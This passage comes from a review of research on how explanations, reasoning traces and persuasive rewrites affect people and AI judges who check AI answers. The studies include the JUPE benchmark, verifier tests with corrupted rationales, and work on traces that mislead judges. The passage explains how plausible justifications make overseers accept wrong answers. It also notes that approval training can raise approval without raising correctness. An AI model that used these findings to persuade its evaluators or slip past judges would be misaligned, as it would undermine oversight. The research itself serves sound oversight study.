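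Evidence from working auditors is less direct. Schaefer and Brazel's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* summarises a survey by Westermann and colleagues of the pressures auditors face. Inspections by the US audit regulator and reviews of their working papers made auditors more sceptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less sceptical. Schaefer and Brazel warn that an inspection can lose its benefit if auditors become preoccupied with producing paperwork to satisfy the inspectors.

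That is a general weakness of judging people by process. An inspector rarely sees the investigation and has to rely on the auditor's own account of it in the file. An auditor can improve the file by testing a doubtful figure or by writing a better justification for leaving it alone, and writing the justification often takes less work.

### Results that came with their own explanations

Emerson's experiment measures the effect of a good result, because the researchers kept the rest of the report the same. To test explanations too, they could have added a paragraph to half the copies of each version, explaining why the longer course of antibiotics did or did not help. That would have created the four groups needed to measure the combined effect.

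In the audit studies, the result and the explanation changed together. As Schaefer and Brazel describe it, the junior who found no misstatement had found a reasonable explanation for the inconsistency. Superiors may have marked the junior down for finding nothing, or because the explanation made the inconsistency look harmless in hindsight and the investigation seem unnecessary. A third case, in which the investigation found neither a misstatement nor an explanation, could separate these possibilities.

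Mahoney came closest to varying an explanation separately from the results. Two of his five versions reported the same ambiguous results, but one discussed them as support for the hypothesis and the other discussed them sceptically. Comparing how many referees noticed the planted contradiction in these two versions would be a direct test. But Boudreau reports detection rates only for the positive and negative results, and with about 13 referees per version, only a very large difference would have been convincing.

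One older experiment suggests that the language a paper is written in can affect how many errors reviewers find. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that his team had given Scandinavian reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. Reviewers rated the English version more highly and more often missed its planted errors. They may have trusted it more because English is the language of the leading journals, but mistakes are also harder to spot in a foreign language.

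## People judging AI answers that come with reasons

Emerson's team changed a paper's result and left the rest of the paper alone, but researchers who study how people use AI usually keep the AI's answer the same and change the explanation that comes with it. Most of them measure whether people accept the answer, and a few also record whether people check it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their participants probably couldn't solve. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants were high school graduates who had studied science and mathematics, but not to the level of the exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time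 they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected. When people saw only the answers, accuracy was 53.8% and they accepted 60.9% of the right answers, so they must have rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong ones and accepted about 53%. The table gives the same calculation for each group and the resulting discriminability (d′) and decision criterion (c, where lower is more lenient).

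| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Case for it | 75% | 58% | 44% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

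Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The figures support "persuasive", because both made people more lenient. "Not informative" is less well supported, because both also raised d′, and the trace raised it about as much as the two-sided explanation did. Unlike the other two, the two-sided explanation made people more accurate without making them more lenient.

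The researchers' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. They are probably right, but this also means the explanations gave people useful information.

The differences for wrong answers are too small to rely on. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. Even if every judgment were independent, the effect of the two-sided explanation on the acceptance of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from a 20-point decrease to an 8-point increase. Another table shows that acceptance of wrong answers was 54% both with and without a trace, so the trace may have had no effect on it. The best-supported differences are in the acceptance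 of right answers, which rose 14 percentage points with the one-sided explanation and 15 with the trace.

Whether leniency is harmful also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same but the AI were right nine times out of ten, people who saw traces would judge 73% of answers correctly, and people who saw both sides would judge 66% correctly. The two-sided explanation would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

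Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations, but only 56.5% of the traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Yet the one-sided explanations came from a different model, which had been given the answer and told to defend it. Like the reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made, these explanations were convincing but didn't describe how anyone had reached the answer.

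These concerns are older than reasoning traces. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training language models on human approval can increase approval without making the answers more correct. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training also makes one-sided explanations more persuasive, and they cite later research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate.

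### Arguing for what people already know

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated how plausible an answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some saw a rationale by GPT-4o for the answer, some saw one against it, and some saw both.

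Across the study's two sets of 50 questions, a supporting rationale raised the average rating of wrong answers from 2.38 to 2.84 and lowered that of right answers from 4.23 to 3.88. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. For example, a reader told that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may conclude that it is only plausible.

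Two-sided rationales didn't help here. They left the ratings of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 2.32, but lowered those of right answers to 3.53, which shrank the gap between them from 1.85 points to 1.22. With supporting rationales alone, the gap was 1.04. The ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters could explain some of the change.

The results probably conflict with those of Palod and colleagues because the participants differed in how much they already knew. Palod and colleagues' participants could barely tell right from wrong answers without help, so almost any relevant argument could improve their judgment. People who already know that a bedroom is private have little to learn from a debate about it, and the case against can make them doubt what they correctly believe. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the case against a correct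 answer only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a rule about symmetry. A reader who is unsure of the answer may learn something from how weak such objections are.

People who know something about a question can also give up their own answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Written explanations led people with no experience of AI to switch to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with experience were harder to persuade even when the AI was right, switching only 51.1% of the time.

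Expertise in the subject only sometimes protects people from being misled by wrong AI answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online group 75.5%. Adding written reasoning raised these figures to 75.0% and 79.7%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. But tutors again did significantly better than the online group when the interface showed the reasoning and also highlighted parts of the text.

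### How often people open the sources

Palod's and Palta's participants had nothing to check the answers against. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a quiz to complete using an AI's answers and the documents behind them, and counted how often they opened the documents. The documents described a fictional company, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

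One version of the interface highlighted doubtful sentences in two colours, one for claims that contradicted the documents and one for claims the documents didn't support. Another version also briefly explained why each sentence was doubtful. People opened the documents 12.25 times per 20 answers with the highlights alone and 9.08 times with both highlights and explanations. Some said the explanations saved effort or served as excerpts from the documents.

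This is only a hint, because there were so few participants. The evidence for any difference among the four versions of the interface was weak (p = 0.06) and depended on the statistical model. The explanations warned people about an answer instead of defending it. If they did reduce checking, an explanation can do so without being reassuring.

Quiz scores changed little when people opened the documents less often. They were 87.5% with the highlights and 86.9% with the explanations added. The program that flagged the sentences was correct on 96.5% of them, so people who trusted it were seldom misled. In a later test without explanations, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the others, though the two sets had different questions, which may have varied in difficulty.

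In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how a larger group, 192 people, checked AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Each answer came with links and a search panel. Everyone saw the same answers, half of them wrong, but the researchers varied how the interface displayed the AI's uncertainty. One display split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each.

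People who saw this display clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also ran fewer web searches (24.7% against 34.2%). The display laid out reasoning that every answer already included, so it wasn't an added explanation in the usual sense. But one participant who skipped the checks explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information".

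Overconfidence doesn't seem to be the reason they checked less. They rated their confidence in their own answers at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no uncertainty information. This fits poorly with Nguyen's idea that people stop investigating when things feel clear. People may also stop because they think the interface has already checked the answer, even if they still feel unsure.

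The missing checks didn't noticeably affect accuracy either, which was 64.6% with the display and 65.7% without it. The checks may not have helped much. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right. Under the stopping rule, a check that seldom catches a mistake may not be worth making, no matter how likely a mistake is.

### An explanation in place of the source

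Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer drawback. Their 162 participants judged details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

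People with the explanation were fastest, taking 25 seconds over each answer they judged correctly, against 46 seconds for people with the article. They accepted 86.5% of the answers, while those with the article accepted 71.5% and those with the paragraphs 64.7%. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 80.8% with the explanation, 85.7% with the article and 83.1% with the paragraphs.

The published accuracy and acceptance rates imply that people shown the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and 98% of the right ones, compared with 26% and 91% for people shown the article and 19% and 84% for people shown the paragraphs. These rates give a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the explanation barely changed people's ability to tell right from wrong. But it made them much more lenient, with a c of −1.16, compared with −0.35 for the article and −0.07 for the paragraphs.

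This doesn't show that the explanation made people choose not to check, because that group had no access to the article. Participants also had a good reason to trust the explanation, because they had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway.

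### Less checking without more mistakes

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. They could open two evidence documents in the same window. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others saw neither.

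| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Explanations clearly reduced checking but did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The d′ values were almost identical across groups, at about 1.0. The study was too small to rule out that explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by around 12 percentage points.

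The explanations probably replaced some reading of the evidence. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, and its explanation quoted a passage from the evidence saying that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader who had seen that passage had less reason to open the document. Participants also said they turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed flawed, and some spotted mistakes in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

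The fact that people opened fewer sources does not by itself show that they became careless. In this experiment, they may have mostly skipped documents that would have told them nothing new. To show complacency, an experimenter would also have to find that people missed errors the unopened documents would have exposed.

### Why the studies disagree

Access to evidence explains much of the contrast between Irons and Warren. Irons's participants got either an article, which let them reject about three-quarters of the wrong answers, or an explanation in its place. Warren's participants got explanations in addition to the evidence, so those who doubted an explanation could still check the evidence. Palod's participants rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation, so an explanation could not make them much worse at catching errors.

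Evidence also has to be convenient to check. Warren and colleagues contrast their results with those of Kim and colleagues (2025), who gave people links to outside sources and found that they clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Since people seldom opened the sources, the benefit may have come partly from seeing that the links were there.

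Difficulty also matters. Irons's participants judged simple details, such as a location, about equally well in every group. The explanation impaired judgment more when the answer was a list or a summary, which people generally judged less accurately and with less confidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that evaluators relied more on surface features as tasks became denser, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks.

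A hard task can also make an explanation more valuable, if the explanation is easier to check than the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) studied this with mazes, varying the effort and benefits of working through the task instead of deferring to the AI. Checking that a highlighted path leads to the exit takes less effort than finding the path. An argument about a physics problem doesn't make the answer easier to check for someone who can't follow the physics.

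Payment doesn't clearly explain the results. Palod's participants earned more for judging well and still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Warren's received a fixed sum and mostly read the evidence. But Warren's participants could easily be cautious, since they could choose more research without having to do it. A busy evaluator who has to do the research might use the AI's verdict more often. None of the four studies that recorded the use of sources varied the pay, so they can't show how much it matters.

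All these experiments probably made people more watchful than usual. Participants knew their job was to judge the AI, and in most of the studies it was wrong far more often than people would tolerate in a product they used every day. Someone who uses a reliable assistant for months gets little practice at catching its mistakes.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether the reasoning behind an AI's answer contained an error, whereas people in the studies above mainly judged whether an answer was right. Each person saw one picture and a short description of a situation, with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable. The researchers varied whether the verdict matched the accepted label and whether the reasoning was sound, skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

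People reported an error in 69.0% of the contradictory explanations and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

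People who missed an error agreed with the verdict more than those who caught one (4.08 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale). They may have stopped examining the reasoning once they liked the conclusion. But finding an error could also have lowered agreement, because participants answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. Their main analysis also averages over right and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a right verdict made people less likely to notice flawed reasoning.

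The tone of the explanation was assigned at random, so its effect is easier to interpret. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those with confident wording. Confident wording did not increase agreement with the verdict or trust in the AI. The percentages appear to include the sound explanations, in which any reported error was a false alarm. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, as well as worse at noticing real ones.

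Everyone in this study saw an explanation and had to look for errors in it. The study can therefore show which flaws people miss when asked to check, but not whether an explanation makes them less likely to check.

### Explanations and a known track record

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an experiment that crosses explanations with success and failure. Across two rounds, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the facts that had influenced the AI's predictions in general or its prediction for that couple. After each final prediction, half of the groups learned what the couple had actually done.

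Learning the outcomes moved people about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's prediction in both rounds. The charts had a smaller, inconsistent effect. Ahn and colleagues had expected outcomes to matter most when people saw no explanation, but they found no interaction between outcomes and explanations. The estimates were imprecise, and even in the larger round an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction remained plausible.

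This is some evidence against the idea that success and explanation together have a special effect on people. But the experiment differs from an evaluator's situation. The outcomes were a mixture of successes and failures, and people learned each one only after making their final prediction. An outcome could therefore affect their trust in the AI's next answer but not their judgment of the current one. A bar chart is also less persuasive than a written argument. And participants had no further evidence to consult, so moving towards the AI's prediction wasn't a failure to check.

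Knowing the outcomes also made people's responses more extreme. The share of responses that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When people followed the AI and then discovered that their first guess had been better, they trusted the AI much less on later couples.

An explanation may matter more after a failure. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which people used an automated aid to decide whether a soldier was present. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might go wrong. With that explanation, they relied on it more. This was an improvement for a reliable aid, but the same explanation could just as easily restore trust in an unreliable one.

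## AI judges shown a plausible explanation

People remember an answer they have already judged, so many experiments on human evaluators show different versions to different people. An AI judge can start each trial with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it the same answer repeatedly and change only the explanation. Cai and colleagues did this with JUPE, a benchmark of 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there.

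GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of the 180 questions in the main set correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen AI judges saw the image, the question and the model's answer, but not the correct answer. Each judge chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

### Real explanations and two controls

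The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation. For the plain justification, GPT-5.4 mini received the answer and explained why it was right. The reasoning trace was the text the model had produced while answering. For each persuasive version, the model rewrote the trace using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement or threats. One plain justification read the final values off a chart of GDP per capita and concluded that Ethiopia was second from the bottom. A persuasive version made the same points but appealed to a "shared, common-sense way of reading the graph".

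One of two further controls was an empty explanation, a fixed paragraph about "key visual elements" that named nothing in the image. If judges accept more answers simply because some explanatory text is present, the empty paragraph should have the same effect as a real explanation. The other was a mismatched explanation, a reasoning trace from another question in the same field. For example, the GDP question came with an account of disease in Tajikistan. This control tested whether specific text with the right sort of vocabulary is enough to make judges accept an answer.

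The table gives average rejection rates for the 14 judges, with the discriminability (d′) and decision criterion (c) that follow from them.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
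| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

All three supporting explanations made judges reject far fewer wrong answers, and neither control did, so the effect seems to depend on the explanation supporting the answer given. But both controls have flaws. Human raters found the empty paragraph harder to read than the real explanations, and a mismatched explanation can point to a different answer, which gives the judge a reason to object. Judges rejected more than half of the right answers when the explanation was mismatched, although the instructions asked only whether the final answer was correct.

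Deliberate persuasion lowered rejections no more than a plain justification did. Three models, two of which were also judges in the experiment, rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique had added, and these ratings did not correlate with how far rejections fell. But the instructions for the persuasive versions were to keep the original evidence and invent no visual details, so the result shows only that rhetoric adds little to an explanation that already supports the answer. A persuader free to invent evidence might lower rejections further.

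The explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. When shown a supporting explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With the empty paragraph, they accepted 10%, which gives an idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

### More lenient, but about as discerning

To get the first row's d′ and c, take the share of right answers accepted, H = 1 − 0.233 = 0.767, and the share of wrong answers accepted, F = 1 − 0.424 = 0.576. Then:

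d′ = z(0.767) − z(0.576) = 0.729 − 0.192 = 0.54

c = −½ (0.729 + 0.192) = −0.46

With a plain justification, H rises to 0.874 and F to 0.703:

d′ = 1.146 − 0.533 = 0.61

c = −½ (1.146 + 0.533) = −0.84

The judges became much more lenient, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed. Averaging over individual judges, Cai and colleagues found that c, which falls as judges become more lenient, dropped by 0.39 with a plain justification, 0.45 with a reasoning trace and 0.39 with persuasion, while d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, rose by 0.04 to 0.09. Values calculated from average rates are close to these, but they are only approximations because z is not linear.

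The evidence that c changed is much stronger than the evidence that d′ stayed the same. For the plain justification, the change in d′ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to +0.26, a wide range when d′ is only about 0.5 to start with.

These judges were too lenient even without explanations. They accepted 67% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, when only 47% were right. With plain justifications they accepted 78%, which increased their overestimate of the model's accuracy from 20 percentage points to 31.

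In JUPE, every answer came with a supporting explanation, right or wrong, so the presence of an explanation was no evidence that the answer was right. Only the explanation's content could help the judges. They had no way of knowing this, and in other settings a good explanation may well be a sign of a good answer.

### Why accuracy hides the loss

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about nine more of the 84 right ones, so it made three more mistakes in 180 verdicts.

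The change in accuracy depends on the share of answers that are right. If four-fifths of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, plain justifications would have raised accuracy from 70% to 76%. If only one-fifth had been right, accuracy would have fallen from 49% to 41%. A developer who tested a judge mostly on right answers could conclude that explanations improve it, then use it to filter a weak model's output, where explanations would lower its accuracy most. Even in JUPE, one judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with explanations although its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

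*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when AI judges compared two answers about an image. The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer even when it was wrong. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer said the name wasn't visible, and the other gave a name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second, although the same model, when asked directly, recognised that the image didn't show the name.

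Judges scored above 65% on the original benchmark, where the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of comparisons. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to about 55%, not much better than guessing.

### The judges that resisted

Explanations affected the eight open models most, lowering the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 20 points on average. That share fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations.

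Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a supporting one. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount for every supporting explanation and for the empty paragraph, so the explanation's content seems to have made little difference to how readily it accepted answers.

With a plain justification, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones. This is weak evidence that it made good use of the explanations, because its d′ without one was only 0.17, barely better than chance, and the empty paragraph improved it too. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, plain justifications cut its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results changed little on the same set, so there is better evidence that Gemini resists plausible explanations than that Luna does.

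Judges that know the subject can still be misled by explanations. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the 14 judges at answering the main questions itself, but it rejected fewer wrong answers when it saw explanations. The remaining 70 questions in JUPE were easy and paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93.2% of these themselves, yet persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six percentage points.

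Judges may be swayed partly because they reason too little. Cai and colleagues ran every judge at its lowest available reasoning setting. But in a separate test, plain justifications still raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale when the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, compared with 14.1 points when they didn't.

### Adding a sentence to the instructions

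Cai and colleagues tried five remedies on ten judges. Each remedy added one sentence to the judges' instructions. The table shows the results for persuasive explanations.

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation shown, nothing added | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
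| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to be conservative restored 6 of the 15.8 points lost to the explanations, and telling them to answer first restored about 3. Warning them about the explanation had almost no effect on average. The conservative instruction worked mainly by making judges stricter with all answers. Two small Gemma models accounted for about three-quarters of its gain, and the other eight judges improved by an average of only two points.

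Asking judges to work out their own answer seems the most promising remedy, but this was a weak test of it because the instructions also told judges to output only the letter of their verdict, which left them nowhere to write an answer down. Zou and colleagues tested a more thorough method called BIRCH, in which the judge first writes a corrected version of the candidate answers, removing anything that the image doesn't support. The judge then compares the candidates with this version, a reference that a warning doesn't provide. BIRCH reduced the preference for informative answers by up to 17% and improved accuracy by up to 9.8%, though these figures aren't directly comparable with JUPE's because the judges were choosing between two answers.

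### Long reasoning chains

JUPE's explanations were short, about 80 to 100 words. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave AI judges the full reasoning traces behind answers to factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The judges had no image or document to consult, so they could rely only on their own knowledge and the trace.

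The researchers report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing that share by the share of answers that were wrong gives the acceptance rates for wrong answers below, which cover questions from one dataset.

| Who answered | Judge | Wrong accepted, without and with trace | Right accepted, without and with trace | d′, without and with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% | 1.02, 0.65 |
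| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% | 1.49, 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% | 1.88, 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17%, 87% | 94%, 97% | 2.50, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12%, 63% | 92%, 78% | 2.59, 0.42 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily misleads weak judges, while strong ones can sometimes use it as evidence. They note that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate when they saw Qwen3-8B's traces. But only 23% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so almost any judge would have become more accurate by rejecting more. Both judges accepted fewer wrong answers but also many fewer right ones, and d′, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise for either. The traces seem to have made them stricter but no more discerning. Chen and colleagues' audits also found some AI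 overseers more willing to reject after reading detailed traces, which suggests that this isn't unusual.

DeepSeek-V3.1's traces had a much worse effect. They made every judge tested accept far more wrong answers, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. JUPE found no clear loss of this kind. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks well structured even when it is wrong. It may also matter that their judges had no evidence to check, while JUPE's judges always had the image.

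The researchers also tried inserting irrelevant but true statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when these came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Since the statements didn't affect whether the answer was right, the judges were partly grading how well the trace read. JUPE's judges did much the same when they rejected right answers with mismatched explanations.

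### Explanations with false details

An AI judge can also receive the evidence as text, which makes an explanation easier to check. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied a system in which a model answers a question from supplied passages and a verifier decides whether the passages support the answer. In the main experiment, the verifier was the same model, called separately. For 400 questions, they varied the rationale while keeping the passages and the answer fixed.

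The original rationales made little difference. On the hardest of the three question sets, the verifier judged 86.5% of answers supported without a rationale and 85.5% with one. This result differs from JUPE's, but the verifier already accepted most answers without a rationale, which left less room for one to raise acceptance.

Zhang and Wu then had a model corrupt the rationales, for instance by replacing a name or date with a wrong one. This changed the verifier's verdict on 34–55% of questions when it was instructed to check the rationale, and on 10–22% when it wasn't. Harmless rewording changed the verdict on at most 4%. The corrupted rationales mostly made the verifier accept fewer answers, because they contradicted passages it could read. JUPE's explanations for wrong answers were harder to catch, because they agreed with the answer and a judge had to interpret an image to find the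 mistake.

The verifier still accepted 16 of 42 corruptions that human auditors had confirmed as valid. In 13 others, it rejected an answer that was still correct. Both mistakes come from giving a single verdict on the answer and the rationale together. With a single verdict, the verifier accepted 66 of 100 questions. When Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately, it judged the answer supported in 90 cases with a swapped name or date, but the rationale faithful in only 12.

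Another verifier, DeepSeek-R1, changed its verdict on only 2–8% of questions when the rationale was corrupted. Like Gemini 3.1 Pro, it seems to have relied mostly on the evidence. This helps protect the verdict on the answer from a false rationale, but a verifier that ignores the rationale can't flag it as false.

### What carries over to human overseers

Palta and colleagues gave the same common-sense answers and rationales to people and to 17 AI models. With supporting rationales, people rated wrong answers a little under half a point higher on a five-point scale and right answers slightly lower. The models rated wrong answers 0.8 to 1.0 points higher and right answers 0.25 to 0.42 points higher. People seem to become doubtful when someone argues for an obvious answer, but the models showed no sign of this.

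So people, like AI judges, tend to accept more wrong answers when shown a plausible explanation, but the size of this effect and the effect on right answers may differ. People also became more lenient in Irons and colleagues' experiment, where an explanation replaced the source and d′ again changed little. There are no comparable figures for people on JUPE's own questions, because its human raters judged only the quality of the questions, reference answers and explanations.

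JUPE also can't show whether an explanation makes anyone check less, because the judges received the image every time and gave only a verdict, whereas a person can decide not to open a document. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered d′ in 40 of 44 comparisons, so the judges did make some use of it. But JUPE didn't measure whether they relied on it less when an explanation was present. A study could measure this by requiring judges to request the image or zoom in on it, then counting how often they do.

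The judges didn't know whether any answer had succeeded either, so JUPE tests the effect of an explanation without a known success. Researchers could easily extend it by telling judges, at random, that the same answers had passed or failed an earlier test. They could then see whether a plausible explanation has more influence after a reported success.

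## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. Cancelling them in 16/65 gives 1/5, or 0.2, when the fraction is about 0.246. The same cancellation can be tried on any fraction below one whose numerator ends in the digit that its denominator starts with. There are 360 such fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators and no zeros, and cancelling gives the right answer for four of them.

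An evaluator who sees that 1/4 is correct has little reason to check how the solver got there. JUPE showed that plausible explanations can lead AI judges to accept wrong answers, but here a judge can accept the correct answer and miss that the reasoning is wrong.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks how to find a counterfeit coin in the fewest weighings on a balance. There are four coins, which should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, and the counterfeit has the wrong weight. A language model correctly answered that it takes two weighings, but its first weighing put the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. With 3 grams against 8, the balance would tip the same way whichever coin was counterfeit, unless the counterfeit was wrong by 5 grams or more. Anyone who followed the model's instructions would probably fail to find the coin. Weighing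 1 and 2 against 3, then 2 and 3 against 5, would work.

### How often it happens

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, and none of those 13 solutions was sound. Such problems often have short answers that are much easier to guess from small cases than to prove.

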